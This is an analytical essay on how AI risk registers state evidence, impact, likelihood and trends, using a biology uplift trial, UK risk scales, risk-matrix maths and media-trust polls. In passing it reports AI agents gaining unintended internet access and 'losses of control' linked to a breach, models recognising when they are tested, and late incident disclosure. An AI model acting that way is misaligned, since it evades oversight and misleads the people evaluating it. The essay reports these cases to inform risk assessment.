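The trial recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no relevant laboratory experience. Of these, 76 were randomly assigned to use the internet without AI. The other 77 could use the internet and any language model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had already taken a four-hour course in using language models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions.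 They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. The trial used a harmless virus, and the assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

The researchers registered their main measure in advance. It was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well) of 0.24 to 2.62. The models could therefore have cut the success rate by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

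Other results were more favourable to the models. In cell culture, 68.8% of the group with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The group with language models also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the four tasks after basic pipetting into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the group with language models completed the step. In the transcripts, the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often produced wrong sequences and reagents for the DNA work, which may explain why the benefit was uneven. Participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

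Because so few people had finished, the researchers fitted a single statistical model to the results of all five tasks, which they had not planned to do, and used it to predict the effect on a "typical" task of this kind. They estimated that language models multiply the chance of success by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (This interval has the same upper end as the earlier one by coincidence.) Under the model, there is about a 14% probability that access to language models does not help at all.

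Recording this trial as "no effect" in a register would be wrong because the trial was too small to show that. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish. With the success rates they actually saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it cannot show that an effect of that size is absent.

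"1.4x uplift" is wrong in the other direction. Slightly fewer people completed the work with language models than without them, but a reader would assume that those with the models completed it 1.4 times as often. The number comes from an analysis that the researchers devised after seeing how few people had finished. It refers to a single typical task, and its interval includes 1, which means no effect, and lower values, which mean worse performance. The same analysis gives 1.32 for the three core tasks combined, and that interval also includes 1.

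GRADE helps word a better entry. Suppose the register's author decides that a doubling of beginners' success rate is the smallest effect that matters. The observed ratio of 0.79 is below that threshold, so the claim to rate is that mid-2025 models did not double the success rate. The evidence starts at high because this was a randomised trial. There is little reason to mark it down for bias, since the trial used blind assessment, registered its plan in advance and counted people who dropped out as failures. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the advance registration makes an unwelcome result harder to hide.

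Precision is the obvious weakness. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues advise reviewers to lower the rating when the confidence interval crosses the threshold, and this trial's interval extends well past 2. The trial had only nine successes, so lowering the rating by one step seems too lenient. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE*, a question-and-answer page about the scheme, allows up to three steps when a study falls far enough below the sample size it needed. Two steps would leave the rating at low, and three would leave it at very low.

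The author's choice of a threshold other than zero matters here. Zeng, Hultcrantz and Tovey (2025) warn that rating the certainty of a benefit or harm is misleading when the estimate is close to no effect. A cell that read "low certainty that AI helps beginners" would wrongly suggest that the main result pointed weakly towards help.

The rating has to fall further if the row is about biological weapons and current AI systems. The trial used models from mid-2025, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last couple of weeks. Developers have since released much more capable ones. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, and the participants did the tasks separately and never had to join them into one project. Someone with better models or more practice in using them might gain more than these beginners did, while someone without a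 laboratory might gain nothing. Hong and colleagues themselves caution against using their results as an estimate of the worst case. An accurate cell might read:

> One randomised trial of 153 beginners, using mid-2025 models, found no clear difference in how many completed the core virus work. With language models, 4 of 77 completed it, compared with 5 of 76 without (ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). An unplanned analysis suggests that the models helped modestly with single tasks (1.42 times, interval 0.74 to 2.62). Certainty is low for mid-2025 models and very low for current models.

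This is long for a table cell. If there is only room for a few words, "one trial, inconclusive, 2025 models" is still better than either short version above.

### The evidence dilemma

A government that read such an entry would have to decide whether to act on it or wait for better evidence, a choice Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to collect and hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave society exposed.

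The executive summary of the 2026 edition describes its risks in ordinary words instead of rating them on a single scale of evidence, and these descriptions include different kinds of claim.

| Risk | What the summary reports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and other crime using AI-generated content | Harms are well documented | How common and how severe they are |
| Manipulation | Real cases exist but are not yet widespread | Whether use will grow |
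| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-associated groups actively use AI | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Several developers could not exclude that their models would help novices | How far material barriers still hold people back |
| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities | Whether tests would reveal those capabilities, since models increasingly recognise when they are in a test |

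"Well documented" is a claim about harm, and "actively use" is a claim about behaviour. "Could not exclude" is much weaker than either, because it means only that something was not ruled out. A register that reworded it as "AI helps novices to make weapons" would misrepresent the source. The entry on loss of control is limited by its date, because the edition covers evidence published before December 2025, about seven months before the Hugging Face breach. A register that copies the phrase "current systems" should therefore include the cutoff date.

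Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is uneven. They consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for weaknesses in computer security. For risks that depend on future capabilities, it consists mostly of modelling, controlled laboratory studies and theory.

The main objection to waiting for stronger evidence is that the systems and their risks will change in the meantime. The last session of the biology trial was on 22 August 2025 and the paper is dated 18 February 2026, so the results were almost six months old when they appeared. By the standard Hong and colleagues used to plan that trial, a new one would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6%. By the time anyone had recruited and trained 700 beginners and analysed their work, the models tested would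 again be old. Another objection is that conclusive evidence of the most severe risks might come only from a disaster.

Still, not every imaginable harm justifies every measure, because governments have limited money and attention, and a rule written for the wrong danger can be hard to remove. Mastrandrea and colleagues observe that authors can frame a finding to avoid either raising false alarms or missing real effects, and that the choice affects which information they emphasise. A government that demanded proof of harm or proof of safety would find neither in the biology trial. Several developers in effect demanded proof of safety in 2025, when they released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. That demand is easier to defend for a filter that a company can adjust next month than for a law that takes years to repeal.

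## Impact and likelihood: how large, how probable, and what multiplying them does

Good evidence that a harm is occurring does not establish how large it is. The specimen table has an Impact Scale column for this, but its entries describe different things. "Society-wide" describes how many people a harm reaches, but not what happens to them. The entry for economic displacement, "200M+ jobs at risk", counts the jobs exposed to the harm, and the number actually lost could be a small fraction of that. The entry for attention manipulation, "Mental health crisis", is an alleged outcome without a number.

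Reach, exposure and outcome can differ greatly. Suppose a video app that uses AI to choose what people watch has 10 million teenage users (the reach), of whom 2 million spend more than four hours a day on it (the exposure), and good studies find that it causes 20,000 extra cases of depression a year (the outcome). If one row of the register gave the app's reach and the next gave a count of 20,000 lost jobs, the app would look 500 times worse than the job losses.

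"Mental health crisis" also describes the condition of a whole population, so the cell implies that AI caused all of it. To be checkable, an entry would need a unit (new cases of depression), a population (the app's teenage users) and a period (a year). It would also need to state whether the figure is a worst case or an expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. An example is "About 20,000 extra cases a year among teenage users, expected value". If nobody has made such an estimate, "Not estimated" would be a more accurate entry than "crisis".

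### Impact scales with defined levels

Registers usually sort impacts into levels because they have to compare deaths with power cuts and lost money. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) uses five levels, from minor to catastrophic. Its 87 risks and eight linked scenarios include floods, pandemics and cyber attacks. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), also from the government, lists seven dimensions of harm: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The government's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023), which describes an earlier edition, includes both public outrage and changes in what people do in the behavioural dimension.

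Assessors then have to combine the dimensions into one level. The 2026 guide says the most severe consequences drive the result. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) applies a similar method to health emergencies but averages its measures. If a disaster scored 5 for human welfare and 1 for each of the other six dimensions, the average would be 1.6, which rounds to "limited". A rule that used only the worst dimension would rate the same disaster "catastrophic".

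UKHSA's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) gives numerical limits for some of its measures. The last column below shows the lowest cost at each level divided by the lowest number of deaths at that level.

| Level | Deaths | Cost to the economy | Cost per death at the lower limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Minor | 0 to 40 | Millions of pounds | Not defined |
| 2 Limited | 41 to 200 | Tens of millions | About £240,000 |
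| 3 Moderate | 201 to 1,000 | Hundreds of millions | About £500,000 |
| 4 Significant | 1,001 to 5,000 | Billions | About £1 million |
| 5 Catastrophic | 5,001 or more | Tens of billions or more | About £2 million |

Deaths rise about fivefold from one level to the next, while costs rise tenfold, so the amount of money treated as equal to one death roughly doubles at each step. This is probably a side effect of choosing round numbers, but it still affects the average.

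The limits also differ between registers, so anyone who copies a "3" from one register into another needs to copy its definition too. In the national register, a "moderate" impact means up to 200 deaths, up to 400 casualties and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*. An event that killed 100 people would fit level 3 there but level 2 on UKHSA's scale. UKHSA says some of its thresholds differ because it focuses on health.

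Some scales use only words, such as the five levels in the *Risk consequence guidance table*, part of the Australian Digital Transformation Agency's guidance for government AI projects. A "moderate" privacy harm involves a breach of "moderate amounts of sensitive data". The descriptions also mix the harm with the response it requires and the publicity it attracts. The description of severe discrimination includes public outrage, and the description of severe damage to the government's reputation includes a minister losing confidence in the agency. If an AI system wrongly rejected thousands of benefit claims and nobody noticed, much of the description of a severe harm would not apply.

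The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* rates harms from AI that people have already reported, using the public AI Incident Database. It has 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. Ten of the categories come from an existing taxonomy, and the initiative added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model assigns the levels in software that the company Arcola AI built and runs.

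An incident can involve several kinds of harm, so the category totals overlap. "Negligible" also includes incidents where nobody reported that kind of harm. The Red List avoids this with a separate Data Deficient category.

According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, its model agrees with a consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, though that may not be very well. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that the database's curators often rated the severity of the same incident differently, partly because the information was incomplete. The reports are also voluntary, so the sample is biased towards events that someone chose to submit.

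The MIT scale rates single incidents and, as the initiative points out, cannot capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as worker displacement. The UK register has a similar gap, because the government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk (a long-term challenge that gradually does damage) and assesses chronic risks by a separate method. The harm in the specimen's attention-manipulation row would therefore be hard to place on either scale. The row's author would have to choose a quantity and track it over time, as with doctors' unaided accuracy.

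### The reasonable worst case

The UK register rates the reasonable worst-case scenario for each risk rather than the typical one. This is the worst plausible version once assessors exclude highly unlikely extremes. The pandemic scenario, for example, assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms. Rating the worst case makes sense for a document that helps people prepare, since a hospital with only enough beds for an average winter would run out in a bad one. But UKHSA warns that its scenarios "are not a prediction of what is most likely to happen".

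The likelihood in the register also applies to that scenario. The government puts the chance of such a pandemic within five years at 5% to 25%. The chance of any pandemic, including milder ones, is higher.

Multiplying the worst case by its probability therefore does not give the expected loss from the whole risk. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a failure of AI software in hospitals kills 1,000 people, and a separate 50% chance of a milder failure that kills 200. The severe failure contributes 50 expected deaths and the milder one 100, for a total of 150. A register that showed only the worst case would leave out two-thirds of the expected loss. Readers who took the 1,000 deaths as a forecast would instead overestimate the expected loss almost sevenfold.

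Deciding which extreme scenarios to exclude is also difficult for AI. Flood planners have records of past floods, but AI experts disagree about whether a permanent loss of human control is plausible. One panel might exclude it as far-fetched and another might make it the worst case, and their impact ratings would differ by several levels, so readers need to know which scenario a rating describes.

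### Likelihood bands and their periods

The UK register and the government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* both have five likelihood levels, but the same number means very different things in each.

| Level | National Risk Register, 2026 | AI Risk Management Toolkit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Below 5% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | 5% to 20% |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | 20% to 50% |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | 50% to 80% |
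| 5 | Above 25% | Above 80% |

A 10% chance is level 4 in the national register and level 2 in the toolkit. The register's top band starts at only 25% because all its risks are relatively unlikely, according to the 2023 methodology. Its bands are narrow at the low end, where most national emergencies fall, and each level is roughly five times as probable as the one below. The toolkit would put anything under 5% in a single band, which is reasonable for risks like a late software update but too coarse for disasters.

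Verbal labels can also confuse readers. The 2026 guide calls the pandemic's 5% to 25% likelihood "High". The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) matches the same band to "highly unlikely", a term from the scale that British intelligence analysts use. Infosecurity Magazine describes a cyber attack on water infrastructure in the 2026 edition as "highly unlikely" too. Both labels are defensible because the probability is high compared with other national emergencies and low compared with everyday events, but a reader who saw only one could easily misjudge the likelihood.

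The government also uses different periods, assessing malicious risks, such as cyber attacks, over two years and other risks over five, because malicious threats can change much more quickly. If an attack has a 10% chance of happening in two years, there is a 90% chance of no attack in that time. At a constant rate, the chance of no attack in five years is 0.9^2.5, or about 77%, so the chance of an attack is about 23%.

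A 10% chance in two years becomes about 23% in five, and both fall within level 4. But a 3% chance in two years becomes about 7% in five, which moves the risk from level 3 to level 4. The 2023 methodology says that its shared scale allows "like-for-like comparison" of malicious and other risks. That claim is too strong, because the same danger can get a lower level just because somebody intends it. The conversion assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful for attacks that use AI, so a register should give the original probability and period alongside any converted figure.

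When a harm is already occurring, the author has to define a further event to rate. For telephone fraud with cloned voices, a useful event to rate would be victims in one country losing more than £100 million to it next year.

### Multiplying the levels

The UK register plots impact and likelihood levels on a grid. Many organisations multiply the two levels, as the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* does. The example below uses the UK likelihood bands and assumes an impact scale with tenfold steps, on which level 3 starts at 100 deaths, level 4 at 1,000 and level 5 at 10,000.

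| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 20% | 0.5% |
| Deaths if it happens | 100 | 10,000 |
| Likelihood level | 4 | 2 |
| Impact level | 3 | 5 |
| Score | 12 | 10 |
| Expected deaths | 20 | 50 |

Risk A has the higher score, but risk B has two and a half times the expected loss. The error comes from multiplying the levels. On a scale with tenfold steps, going up one level means ten times as many deaths, so a level works like an exponent. Multiplying two quantities means adding their exponents, so the way to combine levels of this kind is to add them.

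Adding the impact and likelihood levels gives 7 for both risks, which is closer but still wrong, because a step in likelihood is only fivefold while a step in impact is tenfold. A fivefold step is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold one (the base-10 logarithm of 5). If each likelihood level counts as 0.7, risk A gets 5.8 and risk B gets 6.4, which is the correct order.

The product also depends on which end of the scale gets the number 1. Some organisations use 1 for the worst level. Risk A would then score 2 × 3 = 6 and risk B would score 4 × 1 = 4. Lower numbers are now worse, so risk B would come first, although neither risk has changed. Both numberings keep the levels in the same order, so a ranking that depends on which one is used contains no information about the risks.

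### Cox's argument against risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other, in which each cell has a colour, usually green, yellow or red. It avoids multiplying the levels, but the risk analyst Tony Cox found that it has problems of its own. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, takes the size of a risk to be its probability times its severity and works out which colourings are compatible with that. He has three requirements, which Eight to Late's *Visualising content and context using issue maps* (2009), a blog post, summarises in plain words:

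- **Weak consistency:** every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- **Betweenness:** a small change in probability or severity cannot move a risk straight from green to red, so there must be a colour between them.
- **Consistent colouring:** risks of the same size have the same colour, as far as possible. (It is not always possible, because lines of equal risk are curves and cells are rectangles.)

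The first of these requirements alone rules out many colourings, because it means a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose they meet along a vertical edge, with green on the left, and compare two risks close to that edge, one at the top of the green cell and one at the bottom of the red cell. Their probabilities are almost the same, but the green risk is more severe. It is therefore the larger risk, which violates the requirement.

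If the cell for the lowest likelihood and lowest severity is green, no cell in the lowest-likelihood column or the lowest-severity row can be red. The lowest-likelihood column includes probabilities very close to zero, so every cell in it covers some risks that are smaller than some of those in the green cell.

Some people who compile AI risk registers would put a permanent loss of human control in the lowest likelihood column, at the highest severity. Choosing a colour for that cell is awkward because the lowest band can be very wide. In the UK register, it includes both a chance of one in 600 and a chance of one in a billion. Red would exaggerate the second, and green would make the first look negligible. Dividing the band into smaller ones would help more than any choice of colour.

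Even a matrix that meets all three requirements can reliably compare only a small share of pairs of risks, because only a comparison between red and green is guaranteed to be right. For example, a matrix might have three rows and three columns of equal size, with the worst corner red, the five cells in the lowest row and column green, and the other three yellow. If risks are spread evenly over it, the chance that one of two random risks is red and the other green is 2 × 1/9 × 5/9, or about 12%. Cox estimates that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of random pairs of risks.

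Risks in the same cell can also differ greatly. On the scales from the earlier example, a 6% chance of 1,000 deaths and a 24% chance of 9,000 deaths both score 4 for likelihood and 4 for impact, but their expected losses are 60 and 2,160 deaths.

Cox's most damaging result is that a risk matrix can set priorities worse than random choice when risks become less probable as they become more severe. Take a two-by-two matrix with both scales running from 0 to 1 and divided at 0.5. The low-low cell is green, the high-high cell is red and the other two are yellow. Suppose every risk in the register has a probability and a severity that add up to 0.75. A risk with probability 0.65 and severity 0.1 is yellow, and its size (probability times severity) is 0.065. A risk with probability 0.45 and severity 0.3 is green, but its size is 0.135. Every green risk in this register is larger than every yellow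 one, so an organisation that dealt with yellow risks first would be dealing with the smaller risks first.

Eight to Late notes that this result depends on how the risks are distributed, and that a matrix does better when probability and severity are unrelated. But frequent small harms and rare large ones are a common combination, and AI registers often include both, such as chatbot errors and catastrophes.

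Cox also objects to the severity ratings that go into the matrix and to using its colours to set budgets. A failure that would probably harm nobody but would have a one-in-ten chance of killing 10,000 people has no single severity, so two careful assessors could put it in different rows. How best to spend a budget depends on what each measure costs and how much risk it removes, which the colours don't show. It may be better to spend £1 million on halving a yellow risk than £100 million on slightly reducing a red one.

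### What defenders reply

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematics but argue that it leaves out how people use them. Talbot (2018), who writes about risk management, says that a matrix prompts discussion, keeps a workshop focused, directs attention to the highest priorities and presents complicated data concisely. He thinks the discussion is sometimes more useful than the rating, but concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. In another article, he argues that critics have tested poorly defined matrices in isolation from their inputs. He compares this to a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose that does not reflect how people use the drug.

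He is right that definitions matter. An assessor who uses the UK bands is less likely to be misunderstood than one who chooses between "possible" and "likely". But better inputs don't solve the whole problem. The scores put risks A and B in the wrong order even though the probabilities and numbers of deaths were exact. The benefits of a workshop also don't depend on the score. A team could have the same discussion and write down "20% chance of 100 deaths" and "0.5% chance of 10,000 deaths", which would preserve more of what it learned than scores would.

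The better defence is that there is often too little data for a calculation. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), though highly critical of matrices, observes that people turn to them when they have little or no data. Vei and colleagues make a similar argument for ordinal scales of AI harm, since precise severity scores are often arbitrary. Ranking harms by severity is legitimate, but the ranking alone cannot show whether a rare disaster matters more than a common nuisance.

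Cox's proofs compare a matrix with a correct calculation or a random choice, but for many organisations the realistic alternative is the opinion of the most confident speaker in the meeting. Whether people make better decisions with a matrix than without one is an empirical question that neither a proof nor a consultant's experience can settle.

### A score from 1 to 64

The chipmaker NVIDIA multiplies three factors instead of two. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe a method that gives each hazard a score from 1 to 64:

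Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. The other four measures can each be 0.5, 1 or 2. The first bracket represents severity and the second represents what NVIDIA calls observability, and each ranges from 1 to 4.

A scale from 1 to 64 looks much finer than it is. If all three factors had to be whole numbers from 1 to 4, the product could take only 16 different values. NVIDIA's half points raise that to 36, some of them fractions such as 6.25. No product falls between 48 and 64, yet NVIDIA's example template for assessing disinformation starts with a score of 49.

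The template then lists three controls, which make the hazard less frequent, slower and easier to detect, and gives a remaining score of 5. If the initial score had been 48, the nearest possible value, it could fall to 5 only if the controls lowered the frequency from "high probability" to "very low probability". A reader who saw only the two totals could not tell that the result depended on this optimistic assumption.

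The choice of factors is a bigger problem than the gaps. NVIDIA measures severity by how long a harm lasts and how suddenly it begins, and leaves out the number of people harmed. An accident that killed one person instantly would get the maximum of 4, the same as one that killed 10,000. A permanent harm that builds up gradually, such as the loss of a skill, would get only 2.5. The closest thing to a measure of scale is the "localized" option under predictability.

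Including observability also makes the score a poorer measure of expected harm. A hazard that is easy to detect is less dangerous only if somebody acts on what they detect. OpenAI staff noticed some of their agents' unintended internet access weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but this did not prevent the breach.

Simkin and colleagues think the relative level of risk across models and types of risk is far more valuable than the exact number, which they do not claim means much. They value the relative level because engineers can use it to weigh one principle against another. However, this use depends on the ranking, which multiplying levels gets wrong. The frequency levels also have no percentages attached, so two teams could score the same hazard differently.

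NVIDIA uses a simpler rule earlier in its process. It rates a product from 1 to 5 on intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest rating becomes the product's category. This rule is crude, but it prevents a harmless-looking use from cancelling out a dangerous level of autonomy, which could happen if NVIDIA multiplied the ratings.

### Ranges in place of scores

Few AI developers have said in numbers how much risk they would accept. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all scored 0% on stating their risk tolerance as a quantitative severity times a quantitative probability, and xAI scored 50%. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) later assessed twelve companies' frameworks, and all scored below 25% on defining risk tolerance. The companies'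 thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without measurable conditions.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) reports that a meeting it organised favoured quantitative estimates for AI risks that can be modelled, and systematic qualitative modelling for the rest. A quantitative model shows whether a safeguard makes a harm less likely or less severe. If a risk's score falls from 12 to 8, readers can't tell which has changed unless the register also gives the impact and likelihood levels.

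Rough numbers can still be useful. Where there is little history, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of seeking a precise probability. An author who has such bands can multiply their limits instead of the level numbers.

Risk A has a probability of 5% to 25% and would kill 100 to 1,000 people, so its expected loss is 5 to 250 deaths. Risk B has a probability of 0.2% to 1% and would kill at least 10,000 people, so its expected loss is at least 20 deaths, with no upper limit because the top impact level has none. This matters for AI because the disasters that experts disagree about most would all fall into that level. If the author caps the level at 100,000 deaths, the expected loss for risk B becomes 20 to 1,000 deaths.

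The two ranges overlap between 20 and 250, so the bands alone are not enough to determine which risk is larger. The scores of 12 and 10 did not reflect that uncertainty, and they ranked the wrong risk first.

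## Trend: what is said to be rising, and how one would know

An impact or likelihood level describes a risk at one point in time. The specimen table's Trend column adds a claim that something about the risk is changing. Its entry for epistemic erosion, for example, is just "Accelerating". A trend is a change in some quantity between two dates, and unless an entry states the quantity and the dates, nobody can check it, now or later.

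A rating of "growing" requires at least two comparable measurements, made by asking the same question or running the same test both times. A rating of "accelerating" requires at least three, because it compares one change with another.

"Accelerating" can mean that the yearly increase is getting larger or that the percentage growth rate is rising. Suppose victims in one country lose £10 million to cloned-voice fraud in the first year, £15 million in the second and £22.5 million in the third. Losses rise by £5 million and then by £7.5 million, so they are accelerating in pounds, but the growth rate is steady at 50%. Writing "up 50% a year for two years" would avoid the ambiguity.

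### Six quantities that can change separately

A trend entry for cloned-voice fraud could refer to at least six different quantities.

| Kind of trend | What would be changing |
|---|---|
| Harm | The money victims lose in a year |
| Harm per use | The money they lose for every thousand fraudulent calls |
| Exposure | The number of fraudulent calls people receive |
| Capability | How often a cloned voice fools a listener in a test |
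| Reporting | The share of victims who tell the police or a journalist |
| Assessors' opinion | How serious a panel of experts considers the fraud |

An AI capability and the harm from its misuse can move in opposite directions. Voice cloning could improve while banks stop identifying customers by voice, so that criminals make more calls but steal less with each one. An author would rate the trend "growing" after seeing only a test of the software, but might rate it "falling" after seeing only the banks' records.

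Exposure is often the easiest of the six to measure. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), for example, reports that 24% of people use AI tools to find information, up from 11% in 2024. More than twice as many people are therefore exposed to mistakes in the tools' answers. The harm from those mistakes would have doubled too if the tools were wrong, and people acted on the errors, as often as before, but the survey measured neither.

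### What a rise in reported incidents means

Many claims that AI harms are growing rest on counts of reported incidents. Such a count is the product of three quantities:

Reported incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share reported

Suppose reports of harmful incidents rise by 50% in a year in which use doubles and the share of incidents that people report rises by a quarter. The total number of incidents has then risen by 20% (1.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.2), and the number per use has fallen by 40% (1.2 ÷ 2 = 0.6). These figures count every incident equally, however serious it is.

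The following invented figures fit that case.

| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | +100% |
| Harmful incidents per 1,000 uses | 1 | 0.6 | −40% |
| Harmful incidents | 1,000 | 1,200 | +20% |
| Share reported | 20% | 25% | +25% |
| Reported incidents | 200 | 300 | +50% |

A newspaper could report that incidents recorded in the database had risen by half, and the developer could reply that its product had become much safer to use. Both statements could be accurate, but people outside the company would still be suffering more harm than the year before.

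The result depends heavily on the share reported, which is usually the least known of the three quantities. If that share had stayed the same, total harm would have risen by 50%, as reports did. If it had risen by half, total harm would not have changed, and if it had doubled, total harm would have fallen by a quarter. An author therefore needs an estimate of the share reported to say anything about total harm, and also figures on use to say anything about harm per use.

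### AI incident databases as time series

The AI Incident Database relies on voluntary reports. Nobody knows what share of incidents reaches it, and that share is unlikely to be constant. It probably rises when AI is in the news, when a journalist starts looking for cases, or when a government begins requiring reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which rates the database's incidents for severity, advises readers to treat patterns and trends in the data as "indicative" and to validate them through further analysis.

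It also notes that the reports vary in quality and detail, which could distort a trend in severity even if every incident were reported. For example, if reporters begin to describe injuries in more detail, the model that rates severity may assign higher levels. The initiative has also revised its classification tool repeatedly after spot checks. The ratings remain comparable if each new version re-rates all the old incidents, but a chart that combined ratings from different versions could show a change caused by the software.

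Company disclosures have the same weakness to a greater degree. If the figures in California's complaint (more than 80 losses of control, 27 of them public) are right and refer to the same kind of event, OpenAI had published about a third at most. Publishing the rest would then triple the public count, even if its agents behaved no differently.

The apparent trend also depends on which date an author assigns to each incident. Because OpenAI disclosed incidents late, a chart of its own list by publication date would show a surge in the autumn. A chart by date of occurrence would show a peak in May and June 2026 followed by an improvement, although part of that improvement might disappear as OpenAI found more cases from the later months. The most recent part of any such chart, which readers most want to know about, is the least complete.

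Many of the cases in METR's catalogue of agent incidents came from METR's own evaluations, so if METR ran twice as many evaluations next year, it would probably find more incidents even if the agents were no worse.

A developer could avoid the reporting problem by measuring harm per use directly. Each year it could draw 10,000 conversations at random, check them all for the same kind of dangerous medical advice, and publish the rate. An author could then multiply that rate by the total number of conversations to estimate how often users receive such advice. This would work only for harms that are visible in a conversation and common enough to turn up in the sample, so it would not detect a gradual loss of skills or jobs.

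### "40% decline in information trust"

The specimen's evidence for epistemic erosion is a "40% decline in information trust". The entry does not name a survey, a country or any dates, and "information trust" is not a standard measure. The closest quantity with a long record is trust in news. In most years since 1972, the polling company Gallup has asked Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news "fully, accurately and fairly". The Pew Research Center has asked since 2016 about trust in the information people get from national news organisations.

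| Year | Gallup: a great deal or a fair amount of trust | Pew: a lot of trust or some trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 68% to 72% | – |
| 1997 | 53% | – |
| 1998 and 1999 | 55% | – |
| 2016 | 32% | 76% |
| 2020 | 40% | – |
| 2022 | – | 61% |
| 2023 | 32% | – |
| 2024 | 31% | 59% |
| 2025 | 28% | 56% |
| 2026 | 33% | 62% |

The early Gallup figures and those for 2020 and 2025 come from Gallup's *Trust in Media at New Low of 28% in U.S.*, and those for 2016, 2023 and 2024 come from its *Americans' Trust in Media Remains at Trend Low*. The peak of 55% and the latest figure come from Fischer's *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (2026). The Pew figures come from Pew Research Center's *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen* (2026). Pew asked its question twice in 2025, and the table shows the September result because the 2024 and 2026 surveys were also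 done in September.

The Gallup series can yield a 40% decline in two ways. Trust fell from 55% in 1999 to 33% in 2026, which is 22 percentage points, or 40% of the starting level. It also fell 40 percentage points between the 1970s and 2016, from 72% to 32%. Neither decline supports the specimen's entry, because trust had already dropped to 32% by 2016, before chatbots were in general use. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media are older and may have contributed, but so may many other changes in news and politics over those decades.

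The size and direction of the trend depend on the starting year. Gallup's 2026 figure is down 40% from 1999, down about 18% from 2020, up slightly from 2016 and up about 18% from 2025. Between 2016 and 2026, Pew's series falls from 76% to 62%, while Gallup's hardly moves. The two organisations ask about different things, so an author can't start with one series and finish with the other. Anyone who compared Pew's 76% for 2016 with Gallup's 33% for 2026 would find a large fall that neither organisation observed.

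For a year, there was slightly more evidence for "accelerating". Gallup's figure went from 32% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 28% in 2025, so the second fall was larger than the first. In 2026 it rose by five points. If each poll interviewed about 1,000 people, chance could easily produce a difference of up to four points between two polls, so the falls of one and three points were weak evidence of any decline, let alone an accelerating one. Showing acceleration takes at least three measurements, and more when the series is noisy.

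Politics seems to explain many of the recent changes in trust in the news better than AI does. *U.S. Media Trust* (Saad, 2026) attributes the latest rise mainly to a sharp increase among Republicans. In Pew's surveys, Republicans' trust in national news organisations rose from 40% in September 2024 to 53% in March 2025, and a Republican president took office between those two surveys. Six months later it was back at 44%. Democrats' trust rose by only three points between September and March. It is hard to see how AI could have affected the two parties so differently in half a year.

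These figures cover only the United States, and evidence from elsewhere often measures worry instead. The World Economic Forum cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 58% of respondents worldwide were concerned about telling truth from falsehood in online news. This single measurement cannot show whether the concern is growing. The forum's January 2026 report also describes trust in news as falling. In the United States, both series have risen since.

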